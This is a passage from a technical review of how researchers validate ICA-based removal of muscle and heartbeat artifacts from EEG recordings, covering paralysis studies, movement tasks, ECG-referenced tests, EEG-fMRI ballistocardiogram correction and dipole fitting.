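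Tou, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICA-S3M* that a cap of 32 or 64 electrodes gives ICA too few components to represent all of these generators. The scalp pattern also shifts when a person tenses gradually or switches muscles. As a result, the muscle signal spreads over many components that also carry brain activity, which they call "EMG smearing". Deleting all of these components removes too much brain signal, but keeping them leaves the muscle signal in the data. Hipp and Siegel, who used ICA to reduce both head-muscle activity and the microsaccade spike, gave the same warning.

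Filtering by frequency does not solve the problem. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013) compiles measurements showing that signals from the masseter, which closes the jaw, peak at about 50 to 60 Hz, those from the frontalis, which wrinkles the brow, at 30 to 40 Hz, and those from the muscles at the back of the head and neck near 100 Hz. The jaw and brow muscles produce signals from about 15 Hz to well above 100 Hz, which overlaps with the brain's beta rhythms (about 13 to 30 Hz) and its gamma activity.

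Frølich and Dowding (2018), in *Removal of muscular artifacts in EEG signals*, note that no single device records the muscles the way an EOG or an eye tracker records the eyes. Dimigen could also test eye components while the eyes were still, but the muscles of the head are rarely inactive. *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG*, a study of single motor units, found that some muscles around the head stay active while a volunteer rests. Janani (2019), in *Quantitating tonic muscle activity in head and neck for artefact removal*, explains that many muscles of the head and upper neck contract involuntarily to hold posture and facial expression, even when a person sits back and feels relaxed. A volunteer's resting EEG is therefore not a muscle-free reference.

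### Tensing on request

McMenamin, Shackman and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of ICA-based myogenic artifact correction for scalp and source-localized EEG*, varied muscle activity and brain activity independently in 17 people, which makes it possible to measure undercorrection and overcorrection separately. (Myogenic means generated by muscle.)

Suppose the brain manipulation is closing the eyes, which strengthens the alpha rhythm, and the muscle manipulation is tensing the face. With the face relaxed, an electrode records an alpha power of 10 with eyes open and 20 with eyes closed. With the face tense, it records 18 and 28. A perfect correction returns 10 and 20 in both states of the face. Comparing tense with relaxed while the eyes stay the same tests sensitivity. Any difference that remains after the correction, say 13 when tense and 10 when relaxed, is muscle activity that the correction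 missed. Comparing eyes closed with eyes open while the face stays the same tests specificity. If the correction returns 6 and 12 in both states of the face, it has removed all the muscle activity but also shrunk the effect of closing the eyes from 10 to 6.

The team tried several protocols for deciding which components to discard as muscle activity, eye activity or other artifacts. The protocols removed between one third and three quarters of the variance in the EEG. Eye and muscle signals make up much of the variance in an ordinary recording, so only the specificity test, not the amount removed, could show overcorrection.

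Only some of the protocols performed adequately on the scalp. They did better than the regression methods that the team had tested the year before, also with 17 people, in *Validation of Regression-Based Myogenic Correction Techniques for Scalp and Source-Localized EEG* (2009). Those methods use the power at high frequencies, where muscle dominates, to predict the muscle power in a brain frequency band.

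ICA did poorly when the team used the cleaned data to estimate where in the brain the activity arose, which they attributed to incomplete separation of muscle from brain. Source estimation works backwards from the voltages at all electrodes, so it depends on the pattern across the scalp as well as the power at each site. A small muscle remainder that hardly changes the power at one electrode can still have a consistent pattern across many electrodes, which the estimation then assigns to some region of the brain. On this evidence, ICA cleaning could be good enough for a map of scalp power and still leave misleading activity in a source image made from the same data.

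A published comment offered three other explanations for the leftover errors. One was that muscle and brain components may not be independent enough over time when a recording contains more than one condition. If brain activity changes whenever the volunteer tenses, the two signals vary together, which makes them harder for ICA to separate. This objection is weak for the brain activity that the team varied on purpose, because that activity changed independently of muscle tension, but it does apply to any brain activity that accompanies the tensing.

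The comment also suggested that the human raters had misclassified some components. If so, the algorithm would not be at fault, but the procedure would still have a problem, since laboratories that clean their data this way also depend on raters. Differences between the protocols give the suggestion some support, because the classification rules alone determined whether the results were adequate.

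The last objection in the comment was that brain activity itself may differ between tense and relaxed states. The sensitivity comparison counts any difference that remains after correction as muscle activity. If sensorimotor cortex works differently while a person holds a grimace, a correction that keeps this brain activity fails the test. Recording paralysed people while they try to tense their muscles would show how large any such difference is.

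*Electromyogenic Artifacts and Electroencephalographic Inferences Revisited*, the reply to the comment, argued that signals from the muscles around the skull are "a profound threat" to research on brain rhythms in cognition and emotion. Muscle activity changes with many psychological processes, so muscle tension can differ between conditions even in an experiment unrelated to muscles. Neither the comment nor the reply could determine how much of the tense-minus-relaxed difference came from the brain, because the design included no recording in which the muscles were known to be inactive.

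### Recordings without any muscle activity

In 2007, Whitham and colleagues at Flinders University in Adelaide recorded EEG from two volunteers before and during complete paralysis and found that power above 20 Hz differed 10- to 200-fold. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an international expert review of EEG combined with magnetic brain stimulation, gives the same range for the size of muscle activity relative to EEG between 20 and 100 Hz, especially at electrodes on the side of the head. Whitham and colleagues in 2008 and Pope and colleagues in 2009 published further papers from the same series of paralysis experiments, which eventually included six people.

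Cisatracurium blocks the signal from nerve to muscle without putting the volunteer to sleep, so the muscles that could contaminate the EEG stop working while the brain stays active. Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*. The volunteers, who were staff and colleagues of the EEG unit, reclined in an electrically shielded room and stayed paralysed for about an hour while a ventilator breathed for them through a mask in the throat. A 128-channel system recorded them at rest with eyes closed and during tasks, both before and after the drug took effect.

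How much paralysis reduces gamma power depends on where the electrode sits. *A Novel Method for Reducing the Effect of Tonic Muscle Activity* cites reductions found by the Whitham group of 33% at Cz, on top of the head, and 93% at T8, above the right ear. The normal recording therefore had about 1.5 times the gamma power of the paralysed one at Cz and about 14 times at T8. Even the contamination at Cz may come largely from the reference. The Whitham group subtracted the average of all channels from each channel, and that average included the most contaminated channels, at the rim of the cap, so the subtraction put some muscle signal into Cz.

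To test cleaning methods, Pope and colleagues took each person's cleaned recording from before the paralysis and divided its power by that of the uncleaned recording made during the paralysis:

ratio = power after cleaning, muscles active / power during paralysis.

A ratio of 1 means that the cleaned data hold as much power as the muscle-free data. The ratio was calculated at every electrode for six frequency bands. Without cleaning, power began to exceed the muscle-free level at about 20 Hz. It was about twice that level in the beta band, and the excess was large across the whole scalp in the gamma bands. ICA brought beta power close to the muscle-free level at nearly all electrodes, but the gamma bands stayed heavily contaminated. Over much of the central scalp, ICA raised the frequency at which power diverged from the muscle-free data from about 20 to about 40 Hz. The remaining contamination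 was worst at the front and sides of the head, near the muscles.

Canonical correlation analysis splits the recording into components by how strongly each one correlates with itself from one moment to the next, and this correlation is weak for muscle signals. When a trained classifier selected the components to delete, the method made slightly higher frequencies and a slightly larger area usable than ICA did, but it too left the gamma band severely contaminated.

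The expert review on magnetic stimulation recommends ICA as an effective way to remove spontaneous muscle activity, particularly for studies of beta and gamma. The paralysis recordings support this for beta but contradict it for gamma, unless the analysis stays near the centre of the scalp and below about 40 Hz.

### What the ratio can and cannot detect

A high ratio is good evidence that the deleted components did not capture all the muscle activity, because power that the brain does not produce during paralysis must come from somewhere else. The authors consider changes in mental state as another explanation, but only for the low frequencies. Alpha power at the back of the head was somewhat higher during paralysis, perhaps because the volunteers were alert before the drug and relaxed once it took full effect. A change of this size could not explain the gamma excess, which is many times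 larger and increases towards the muscles.

A ratio of 1 is weaker evidence, because it depends only on total power. Suppose the brain contributes a gamma power of 1 and the muscles 9, so that the ratio before cleaning is 10. A correction that removes 95% of the muscle power and none of the brain power leaves 1 + 0.45, a ratio of 1.45. A correction that removes 95% of the muscle power and 45% of the brain power leaves 0.55 + 0.45, a ratio of 1. The second ratio looks better, even though that correction removed almost half of the brain's power. Researchers can't detect this loss by comparing waveforms, because the two recordings come from different times.

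The samples are also small, with two people for the early results and six for the later ones. The group has used recordings from those six in papers over 13 years, so agreement among these papers comes partly from shared data. The direction of the main finding is safe, since a difference of ten times or more doesn't need a large sample, but how well a cleaning method works in other people is much less certain. The volunteers also rested their heads on a recliner, so Pope and colleagues expect more neck-muscle contamination in studies where people sit with the head unsupported.

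### Using the spectrum to recognise muscle

The group also used the paralysed recordings to develop a rule for finding muscle components. Power in brain signals falls steeply as frequency rises, while muscle keeps its power over a wide range. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of a component's power against the logarithm of frequency, from 7 to 70 Hz, is therefore steep for a brain component and flat for a muscle component. Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic determination of EMG contaminated components*, used the slopes of muscle-free EEG to choose the threshold at which a component counts as muscle.

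They found that ICA cleaning with this rule reduced muscle contamination up to roughly 50 Hz and left about as much of it as cleaning by hand did. They then applied the rule to existing recordings from three other groups of people to check whether it harmed known brain responses. The cleaning preserved the rise in alpha power when the eyes close, the response to rare tones among common ones, and the brain's rhythmic response to flickering light and pulsing sound. Some responses became stronger or appeared only after cleaning.

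These checks show that the rule did not destroy several well-known responses, which is a useful test of specificity. But most of these responses are strong at low frequencies, where muscle activity is weakest and a correction has the least to remove. The checks therefore provide less evidence about whether the cleaning preserves weak cortical gamma activity, the signal that muscle is most likely to obscure.

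The slope of a component's power spectrum doesn't show whether the component mixes brain and muscle activity. Suppose a component carries brain activity with a power of 100 at 7 Hz and 1 at 70 Hz. Its power falls a hundredfold over a tenfold range of frequency, so the slope is −2. If muscle activity adds a power of 4 at both frequencies, the totals become 104 and 5, and the slope between these points is about −1.3. A rule that rejects slopes flatter than −1 would keep the component as brain, although muscle supplies 80% of its power at 70 Hz. Components like this may be why ICA cleans beta well and gamma poorly. A stricter threshold would catch them, but it would also delete the brain activity that dominates them at low frequencies.

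### Adding the surface Laplacian

The Flinders group got much closer to muscle-free data by combining ICA with the surface Laplacian, which estimates how much current flows out through the skull beneath each electrode. In its simplest form, the Laplacian subtracts the average voltage of the surrounding electrodes from each electrode's voltage. Suppose a distant muscle adds 10 µV to an electrode and to all its neighbours, while a patch of cortex directly below adds 5 µV to the electrode and 2 µV to each neighbour. The electrode records 15 µV and its neighbours 12 µV, so the difference is 3 µV, all of it from the cortex.

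*Surface Laplacian of scalp electrical signals* identified and deleted muscle components by hand, then applied the Laplacian. Comparison with recordings from paralysed volunteers showed that the combination strongly suppressed muscle contamination at all scalp sites and frequencies. The usual brain responses remained detectable, including alpha activity with closed eyes and the early responses to tones.

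In the 2022 comparison, the Laplacian alone left little or no muscle contamination over the central scalp, even up to 100 Hz, because there is no muscle directly underneath. It fails near the edge of the cap, where muscle is the nearest generator. ICA sometimes improved the Laplacian result markedly at the few contaminated electrodes on the sides and back of the head. Clean data at the centre, where the combined method does best, are therefore mostly evidence for the Laplacian and provide little evidence about the muscle components.

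The Laplacian also removes some brain signal. In the example above, it kept only 3 of the 5 µV from the cortex, and it would completely remove a brain signal that reached all the electrodes equally. Pope and colleagues recommend recording with at least 64 channels, cleaning with ICA or canonical correlation, applying the Laplacian and relying on the central scalp. When they reviewed recent studies of resting beta and gamma activity in psychotic disorders, they found none that based its results only on adequately cleaned data from central sites below 30 Hz.

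### A movement that pulls brain and muscle power apart

Paralysing volunteers requires an anaesthetist and a ventilator. Frølich and Dowding used a simpler manipulation with 18 people, who pressed a brake pedal with the right foot about once a second for five minutes. The beta rhythm over the motor cortex weakens before and during a voluntary movement, an effect called event-related desynchronisation. The volunteers tended to move their heads along with the foot, which sent a burst of muscle activity across the scalp at each press. Beta power therefore falls if brain activity dominates the recording and rises if muscle activity does.

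Frølich and Dowding expressed the power P(t) at each moment as a change from a reference period:

change(t) = (P(t) − P_ref) / P_ref,

where P_ref is the average power from 1,200 to 800 ms before the peak of leg-muscle activity. As their score they took the highest value of this change within 100 ms of the peak. Uncleaned data should give a positive score. A method that removes muscle and brain alike gives 0, and one that removes only the muscle gives a negative score, because the brain's drop in power becomes visible. The published scores evidently are percentages, since power cannot fall by more than 100%.

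The team recorded 64 channels and filtered the data to 2–45 Hz. They compared three forms of ICA (extended infomax, FastICA and TDSEP, a close relative of the SOBI method that Sun and colleagues used) with two methods designed to extract rhythms. Fourier-ICA applies ICA to short stretches of the signal's spectrum, and spatio-spectral decomposition (SSD) finds the electrode weights that give the most beta power relative to neighbouring frequencies. They trained each form of ICA twice, once on the 2–45 Hz data and once after a 14 Hz high-pass filter. As in Dimigen's study, they used the high-pass filter only for training and applied every solution to the same 2–45 Hz data. They used an automatic classifier to select the brain components to keep, except for SSD, where they kept the five best.

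They also calculated each method's dipole score, which is the percentage of its components with a scalp map that a single equivalent dipole reproduces with less than 10% error.

| Method | Peak beta change (lower is better) | Dipole score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 5.70 | not applicable |
| Infomax | −0.28 | 7.00 |
| TDSEP | −0.50 | 5.50 |
| FastICA | −1.44 | 5.00 |
| TDSEP, 14 Hz filter | −1.64 | 3.17 |
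| SSD | −3.98 | 1.56 |
| FastICA, 14 Hz filter | −4.02 | 4.50 |
| Fourier-ICA | −4.47 | 4.89 |
| Infomax, 14 Hz filter | −5.46 | 6.44 |

Infomax without the 14 Hz filter has the best dipole score and the worst peak score of the eight methods. SSD has the worst dipole score but removed the burst far better than any unfiltered form of ICA. The rank correlation between the two scores over the eight methods is about −0.3, which with so few methods is no evidence of any relation. The filter significantly improved the peak scores of the ICA methods and significantly lowered their dipole scores, so a laboratory that chose its procedure by counting dipoles would have left the filter out and kept more muscle activity in the beta band. Frølich and Dowding stress that filtered infomax ranked first on both measures among the five methods in their best versions, but the two measures do not agree on the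 rest of the list.

The filter probably helps because, as Dimigen noted, ICA is biased towards the strongest signals, which in EEG are mostly slow. Frølich and Dowding advise such a strict filter only for researchers who don't need the low frequencies afterwards.

### How far the opposed effects can be trusted

A score near zero is ambiguous. Unfiltered infomax's score of −0.28 could mean that leftover muscle activity cancelled the drop in brain power, or that the correction removed both signals. Leftover muscle activity is more likely, because unfiltered infomax removed less power from the reference period than every other method except unfiltered TDSEP.

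Strongly negative scores can also mislead, because the score is a ratio. Suppose beta power in the reference period is 20, half from the motor cortex and half from brain areas unrelated to the foot. If the motor cortex's power drops from 10 to 9, the recorded change is −5%. If a method deletes the other areas' activity, the change becomes −10%, so the score improves because brain activity was removed. Filtered infomax, the best method, removed more reference power than any method except SSD, so part of its lead may come from this. SSD removed the most but didn't score best, which suggests that the loss of power doesn't explain the whole ranking.

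The timing of the reference period is another weakness. If people pressed the pedal exactly once a second, the previous press would fall in the middle of the reference period, about 1,000 ms before the current press. Muscle activity from the previous press would then raise the reference power, so the scores would understate the uncleaned burst. This may help explain why the average uncleaned peak is only 5.70%, and it makes the absolute sizes of the scores less informative than their order.

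Even the ranking of the methods is partly uncertain. The best version of each of the five methods did significantly better than no cleaning, but the only significant difference among them was that filtered infomax beat filtered TDSEP. Frølich and Dowding call their measure heuristic and acknowledge that they did not know the true brain signal for certain. Their strongest finding is that ICA reduced the muscle burst considerably even though the head movements coincided with the motor cortex activity that controls the foot, which violates ICA's central assumption of independence. Simulations that mix clean EEG with unrelated muscle activity cannot show this.

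### Cued facial movements and a reference made with ICA

In July 2026 Tou and colleagues again had people contract muscles on request, this time to build recordings with a known clean signal. Twenty-nine adults, with an average age of 66.5, wore a 128-channel cap and imitated six facial movements from short video clips: lowering the brow, raising the brow, clenching the eyes, opening the mouth, wrinkling the nose and squinting. Each person completed 12 trials, each with five seconds of rest followed by a four-second clip.

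For each trial, the team took the middle 4.5 seconds of rest and the middle 2 seconds of movement. They ran ICA separately on the joined rest segments and the joined movement segments. A trained rater then judged every component in every trial, making 11,025 judgments. The team built the clean signal from the rest components that the rater called clean, and the artifact from the movement components that the rater called artifactual. They then added each artifact to the clean signal at a random point, so that they knew both parts of the mixture.

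They used these recordings to test a method that removes muscle activity from within components instead of deleting whole components. The program splits each component's time course into ten-second windows and models brain activity as a sum of damped oscillations in the usual frequency bands. It models muscle activity as broadband noise with a peak at 65 Hz, estimates the probability that muscle activity is present at each moment, and subtracts it before recombining the components.

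The relevant comparison is between this method and ordinary ICA cleaning, in which a widely used automatic classifier chose the components to delete. Compared with deleting components, cleaning inside them gave a significantly smaller error and a closer match to the clean waveform over the front, sides and back of the head. It also did better than applying the same model directly to the electrodes without ICA. ICA therefore helped, but deleting whole components left muscle activity in the data or removed brain activity that this method could recover.

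*ERASE for removal of EMG artifacts* (2020) also suggests that the muscle components from conventional ICA miss some of the muscle artifact. Its method adds real or simulated muscle recordings to the ICA inputs. This removed on average 26% more muscle artifact than conventional ICA, reportedly without losing the underlying EEG features.

Tou and colleagues' reference signal has the same weakness that they set out to fix. If the movement components also contained brain activity, as expected from smearing, that activity counts as muscle in the test, and a method scores better for removing it. Any muscle activity left in the rest components that the rater called clean counts as brain activity. Placing the artifacts at random also makes muscle and brain activity independent of each other, which they were not in the pedal experiment. In a separate, fully simulated test, the method cut the relative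 error from 0.83 to 0.23, but the team generated the simulated muscle activity with the type of noise process that the method assumes.

One rater labeled the whole dataset, and no second person checked the labels. To estimate how consistent the rater was, Tou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the rater's decisions from measurable properties of the components, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Its agreement with the rater, corrected for chance, was 0.61 for rest and 0.60 for movement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They take this as a lower bound on the rater's consistency but concede that predicting a rater's decisions is not the same as having the rater judge the components twice. Agreement would also be high if the rater consistently mistook muscle components for brain components.

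## Do heartbeat components follow the heart?

Volunteers can blink or clench their jaws on request, but they cannot start or stop their heartbeat, so researchers record exactly when the heart beats. An electrocardiogram (ECG), taken from two or more electrodes on the chest or limbs, shows a tall spike called the R peak whenever the heart's main chambers receive the signal to contract. A heartbeat component should show the same waveform around every R peak. But artifacts with different physical causes all follow the R peak, and so does the brain's response to the heartbeat.

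### What a heartbeat does to the recording

The heart's electric field spreads to the scalp by volume conduction and produces the cardiac field artifact. The field reaches the electrodes without delay, so the artifact's waveform resembles the ECG. The pulse artifact is mechanical. Each beat sends a pressure wave through the arteries, which slightly moves nearby electrodes and changes the voltage. Tamburro, Stone and Comani (2019), in *Automatic Removal of Cardiac Interference (ARCI)*, place the pulse artifact 200 to 300 ms after the cardiac field artifact.

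The ballistocardiogram occurs only when people record EEG inside an MRI scanner, where the pulse moves the head, scalp and blood through a strong magnetic field and induces voltages at the electrodes. *Clustering-Constrained ICA for Ballistocardiogram Artifacts Removal in Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* reports amplitudes of up to 400 µV in a 3-tesla scanner, six to eight times that of the EEG.

Without an ECG, it can be hard to tell which artifact a component contains. In *Independent Component Analysis as a Tool to Eliminate Artifacts in EEG*, Iriarte, Urrestarazu and colleagues (2003) tested ICA on short recordings from two epilepsy patients and identified the heartbeat by eye, as a spike that came about once a second. In their example, deleting the one component that held the artifact changed the signal at one electrode (the original and cleaned traces had a correlation of 0.44) and left the others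 almost untouched (correlations above 0.99). They attributed the artifact to the heart's electrical activity, which fits its spiky shape. But the heart is far from the head, so its field should reach many electrodes, and an artifact at only one could also come from an artery underneath. Measuring the artifact's delay after the R peak would have distinguished the two.

### Using the ECG as a reference

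Researchers usually check this by averaging the component's time course around each R peak, which mostly cancels activity unrelated to the heartbeat and leaves heart-related activity. In *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, Steinfath, Herzog and colleagues (2025) did this from 50 ms before to 600 ms after each R peak, averaged the ECG in the same way, and marked a component as cardiac if the two averages correlated above 0.8.

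Averaging across heartbeats makes the test more sensitive, but it can also hide brain activity mixed into the component. Suppose a component contains heart signal with a variance of 1 and unrelated brain activity with a variance of 9. If the heart signal has exactly the shape of the ECG, the raw time course correlates with the ECG at 1/√10, or 0.32. Averaging over 300 beats, about five minutes of recording, reduces the variance of the brain activity to 9/300 = 0.03, and the correlation rises to 1/√1.03, or 0.99. The component easily passes the test, but deleting it removes nine times as much brain activity as heart signal, measured by variance.

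The test can also miss a pulse component, because the pulse wave arrives late and doesn't look like the ECG. Phase consistency is a better measure for this case. It is related to coherence, which measures whether two signals keep a constant phase relation at a given frequency. A component passes if it is at the same point in its cycle at every R peak, whatever its delay or shape.

Few laboratories use either measure. Steinfath, Azanova and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, reviewed 132 studies of the brain's response to heartbeats. Of the 69 that deleted cardiac components, seven used phase consistency with the ECG, two used correlation, and 37 selected the components by hand.

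Tamburro and colleagues designed their 2019 method for recordings without an ECG, such as those made during sport, but checked it against ECGs from 16 resting volunteers. They compared power spectra instead of time courses. The spectra of the 23 components that their program classified as cardiac correlated with the ECG's spectrum at 0.67 on average, against 0.24 for the rest. This is weaker evidence than an average around the R peak, because a power spectrum does not show when each heartbeat occurred. The program had also selected components whose strongest frequency lay in the range of heart rates, so part of the agreement came from the selection itself.

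### How often a heartbeat component appears

Steinfath and colleagues applied their 2025 procedure to 31-electrode recordings from 1,739 people with an average age of 70. After a manual review, they removed an average of one heart component per person (standard deviation 1.08, range 0 to 5). If the mean was exactly 1, a spread this large implies that at least a fifth of the people had no such component. The components accounted for an average of 5.47% of the variance.

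Tamburro and colleagues split the same recordings into 20, 50 or 80 components and had two experienced investigators look for heartbeat components among them. The recordings came from two groups. In one, volunteers kept their eyes closed, and each contributed one recording with gel electrodes and one with dry electrodes. In the other, volunteers blinked and moved their eyes on request, and the team chose 24 of 43 recordings because the heartbeat was clearly visible in them.

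| Recordings | Number | Heartbeat components, 20 in total | 50 in total | 80 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for visible heartbeat, gel | 13 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Chosen for visible heartbeat, dry | 11 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Eyes closed, gel | 16 | 2 | 3 | not run |
| Eyes closed, dry | 16 | 7 | 7 | not run |

Quadrupling the total number of components barely changed the number of heartbeat components for dry electrodes and added six for gel, so a finer decomposition did not split the heartbeat into many components. Most of the eyes-closed recordings, which the investigators had not chosen for their artifacts, had no heartbeat component. Across all decompositions, the investigators attributed 69 of the 97 heartbeat components in the recordings chosen for their artifacts to the heart's electrical activity and 28 to the pulse. In the eyes-closed recordings, they attributed only 6 of 19 to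 electrical activity.

The results differ for MEG, the magnetic counterpart of EEG. In *Age-related changes in 'cortical' 1/f dynamics are linked to cardiac activity*, Schmidt, Danböck and colleagues (2025) found at least one component that correlated with the ECG above 0.4 in 637 of 655 people. Vigário's group in Helsinki had also found a separate heartbeat component in an early MEG recording.

When ICA finds no heartbeat component, the heart's signal may be too weak to matter, or ICA may have spread it across components that also contain other activity. Researchers can't tell which is true from the missing component alone, so they have to check the cleaned data for heart signal.

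### What remains after removal

Schmidt and colleagues did this with 20 people who rested while the team recorded EEG from 32 channels, MEG and an ECG at once. They deleted every component that correlated with the ECG above 0.4, then estimated how well the ECG still predicted the cleaned recording. Their model was

y(t) = Σ h(τ) x(t − τ),

where x is the ECG, y the signal at a sensor and h(τ) the weight of the ECG at a delay of τ. An electric field arrives instantly, so it produces a peak in h at zero delay, whereas a brain response to the heartbeat must come later. After the deletion, the peak at zero delay disappeared from the MEG but not from the EEG, where it only shrank.

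They also ran the model in reverse, to reconstruct the ECG from all the cleaned channels. The reconstruction was better than chance for both EEG and MEG, and better for EEG. The reverse model used delays of up to 250 ms in either direction, so it may have drawn on real brain responses as well as leftover artifact. The peak at zero delay is therefore better evidence of undercorrection.

The heart components from the EEG also resembled the ECG less than those from the MEG, which suggests that ICA had separated them less cleanly. Schmidt and colleagues mention the number of sensors as a possible reason. The MEG system had 306 sensors and the EEG cap had 32, so a denser cap might do better.

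Lowering the threshold removes more of the heart signal but risks deleting brain activity. Their main analysis illustrates this risk. They measured how steeply MEG power falls with frequency, a property that many researchers interpret as cortical, and tested whether it changed with age across many sensors and frequency ranges. The slope became steeper with age in 25% of the tests on the full data, in 0.5% after they deleted the heart components, and in 60% of the tests on the heart components alone. If those components contain only heart signal, most of the steepening came from the heart. If they also contain cortical activity, the deletion removed some of the brain's own ageing effect. We cannot tell which is true from the components' correlation with the ECG, for the reason in the example above.

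Tamburro and colleagues measured the leftover artifact in ten stretches of one recording where the heartbeat was visible. They divided the largest value in the 300 ms around the beat by the largest value in the 100 ms before it and expressed the ratio in decibels. Deleting the electrical components reduced it from 11.9 to about 1.5 dB, which they report as a reduction of 87% or more. In amplitude, the artifact's peak fell from about four times the background to about 1.2 times. Even a clean signal would probably give a ratio slightly above 1, because the first window is longer. The pulse components gave a similar result in another recording. The correction worked well in these stretches, but visible artifacts are the easiest for ICA to isolate. *A new ICA-based fingerprint method for the automatic removal of physiological artifacts* (Tamburro, Fiedler and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier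 version of the method, which reduced the heartbeat artifact by only 33%, compared with 82% for blinks.

### When the brain also responds to the heartbeat

Averaging the EEG around R peaks reveals the heartbeat-evoked potential, a small wave that neuroscientists use to study how the brain processes signals from the body. The wave measures about 0.5 to 2 µV, so a little leftover cardiac field can be mistaken for it. In an ordinary experiment, the cardiac field mostly averages out because heartbeats fall at random times relative to the pictures or sounds. Averaging around R peaks instead preserves the cardiac field along with the brain's response.

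Suppose the averaged signal at one electrode is

y(t) = c e(t) + b(t),

where e is the averaged ECG, c the fraction of it that reaches the electrode, and b the brain's response. If y is 1.5 µV at 300 ms and the ECG reads 300 µV, then c = 0.002 gives a brain response of 0.9 µV, while c = 0.005 gives none. Both fit the data perfectly. Any increase in c can be offset by a change in b, so the ECG alone cannot separate artifact from response.

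One option is to estimate c at the R peak, before a nerve signal from the heart has had time to reach the cortex, and apply it to the rest of the beat. But the direction of the heart's current changes during the beat, so the T wave, which appears in the ECG around 300 ms as the heart muscle resets, can reach the scalp with a different c. Steinfath and colleagues note in their 2026 review that a single pair of ECG electrodes may not capture a three-dimensional field, yet 67% of the studies reviewed used only two electrodes.

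ICA may merge the cardiac field and the brain's response to the heartbeat into one component, because both follow the same beat and so are not independent. In *Attention, in and Out*, the researchers removed components that rose at the R peak and had a typical cardiac scalp map, then compared the heartbeat-evoked potential before and after. The comparison shows how much the correction changed the potential, but not whether the removed part came from the heart or the brain. Other studies avoid the problem by analysing only part of the beat, often 455 to 595 ms after the R peak, when the heart's field is weakest, but this misses any earlier response.

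A null test can rule out a different error. Steinfath and colleagues (2025) had people press a button when they heard a rare tone. As predicted, the heartbeat-evoked potential over the back of the head was smaller before tones that produced a large brain response. But the differences were just as large when the team shuffled the times of the R peaks and repeated the analysis (p = 0.95 and 0.76 for the two main effects). Copying the times of the tones into recordings made at rest also reproduced the pattern, so the predicted effect had nothing to do with the heartbeat.

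Shuffling destroys the timing of the cardiac field as well as that of the brain's response, so an effect that passes this test could still be an artifact. When the team compared rest with the task, after subtracting the average signal around random times, several differences in the heartbeat-evoked potential survived the shuffling. But the ECG also differed between rest and task, most strongly at 276 ms, during the T wave. The team found no relation between the size of people's ECG changes and the size of their EEG changes. They concluded that the cardiac field alone did not explain the differences, but acknowledged that they had only one ECG channel. This comparison across people also loses power if c varies from head to head.

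### The ballistocardiogram

Inside an MRI scanner, the heartbeat artifact is easy to detect but much harder to remove. The methods review *EEG-Informed fMRI* lists three mechanisms: the head rotates as the heart pumps out blood, the scalp expands over its arteries, and the blood, which conducts electricity, generates a voltage as it flows through the magnetic field. Each mechanism has its own scalp map and timing, so the combined map changes during the beat.

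A method with fixed maps needs several components to capture an artifact whose map changes during the beat. Suppose the artifact at three electrodes is (100, 50, 0) µV early in the beat and (0, 50, 100) µV later, for the same length of time. The best single map captures 60% of the artifact's power, and a second map is needed for the rest. Real artifacts also vary from beat to beat. The components will not necessarily correspond to the three mechanisms, because the same pulse drives all three and they are therefore not independent.

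Most laboratories therefore start with a method other than ICA. *Artifact Reduction in Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, a review of studies from 2016 to 2019, found that about a third of them only subtracted an average artifact waveform timed to the heartbeat. Another 14% used an optimal basis set, which also subtracts the waveform's main patterns of variation. *EEG-fMRI: Ballistocardiogram Artifact Reduction by Surrogate Method* removed four such patterns, the default in a common software package. Another 13% used ICA, which the review recommends for removing the artifact that other methods leave behind.

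How well ICA removes the heartbeat artifact depends on which components the researcher deletes. *Removal of Pulse Artefact from EEG Data Recorded in MR Environment* compared eight versions of ICA at 3 tesla, all combined with an optimal basis set. Changing the stretch of data used for ICA made little difference, but the rule for selecting components mattered. A rule based on how a component's frequencies change over time separated artifact from brain components best.

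The artifact grows with the scanner's magnetic field, and at 7 tesla it can make familiar EEG patterns hard to see. Even at 3 tesla, correction must be very precise. Removing 99% of a 400 µV artifact leaves 4 µV, which is larger than a heartbeat-evoked potential.

During MRI, flowing blood also disturbs the ECG, making it a less reliable reference. *Quantitative Confounder Analysis of Electrocardiogram Signals in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance* compared 1,447 ECG recordings made during heart scans with baseline recordings. The average similarity was 97% at 1.5 tesla, 91.4% at 3 tesla and 50.4% at 7 tesla. These figures may not apply exactly to brain scans, in which the chest lies away from the centre of the magnet. But at 7 tesla, a component could match the ECG poorly because the ECG itself is distorted. In *ECG-based gating in ultra high field cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, Krug, Rose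 and colleagues (2013) applied ICA to the ECG to separate the heart's signal from the disturbance.

For these reasons *Artifact Reduction in Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* recommends extra hardware, such as loops of carbon wire on the cap. The loops pick up the voltages induced by movement in the magnetic field, so they can measure the ballistocardiogram directly instead of inferring it from the timing of the heartbeat. Only about 4% of the studies it reviewed used such hardware.

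## What does a good dipole fit prove?

Researchers can film, paralyse or record directly from the eyes, muscles and heart, but they usually can't record directly from a patch of cortex because that requires electrodes inside the skull. They therefore judge most cortical components by their scalp maps. They search for the equivalent dipole, the single point current whose predicted map best matches the component's map, and interpret a close match as a sign that the component comes from one small region of the brain.

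### Why a patch of cortex resembles one dipole

Most brain-generated EEG comes from pyramidal cells, which lie side by side, perpendicular to the surface of the cortex. When synapses activate a cell, current flows along its length and returns through the surrounding tissue. The fields of neighbouring cells add up if the cells are active together and largely cancel if they are not. *Electroencephalographic Brain Dynamics Following Manually Responded Visual Targets* compares a synchronous patch of cortex to a tiny flashlight battery pointing out of the cortex, because the two produce nearly the same field at the scalp.

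*Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) gives anatomical reasons to expect these patches to be compact. Cortical neurons are far more densely connected within about 100 µm than over longer distances, inhibitory cells have no long-range connections, and most fibres between the cortex and the thalamus run at right angles to the cortical surface. Activity should therefore synchronise more easily within a patch than between distant areas, although some distant areas are also strongly connected.

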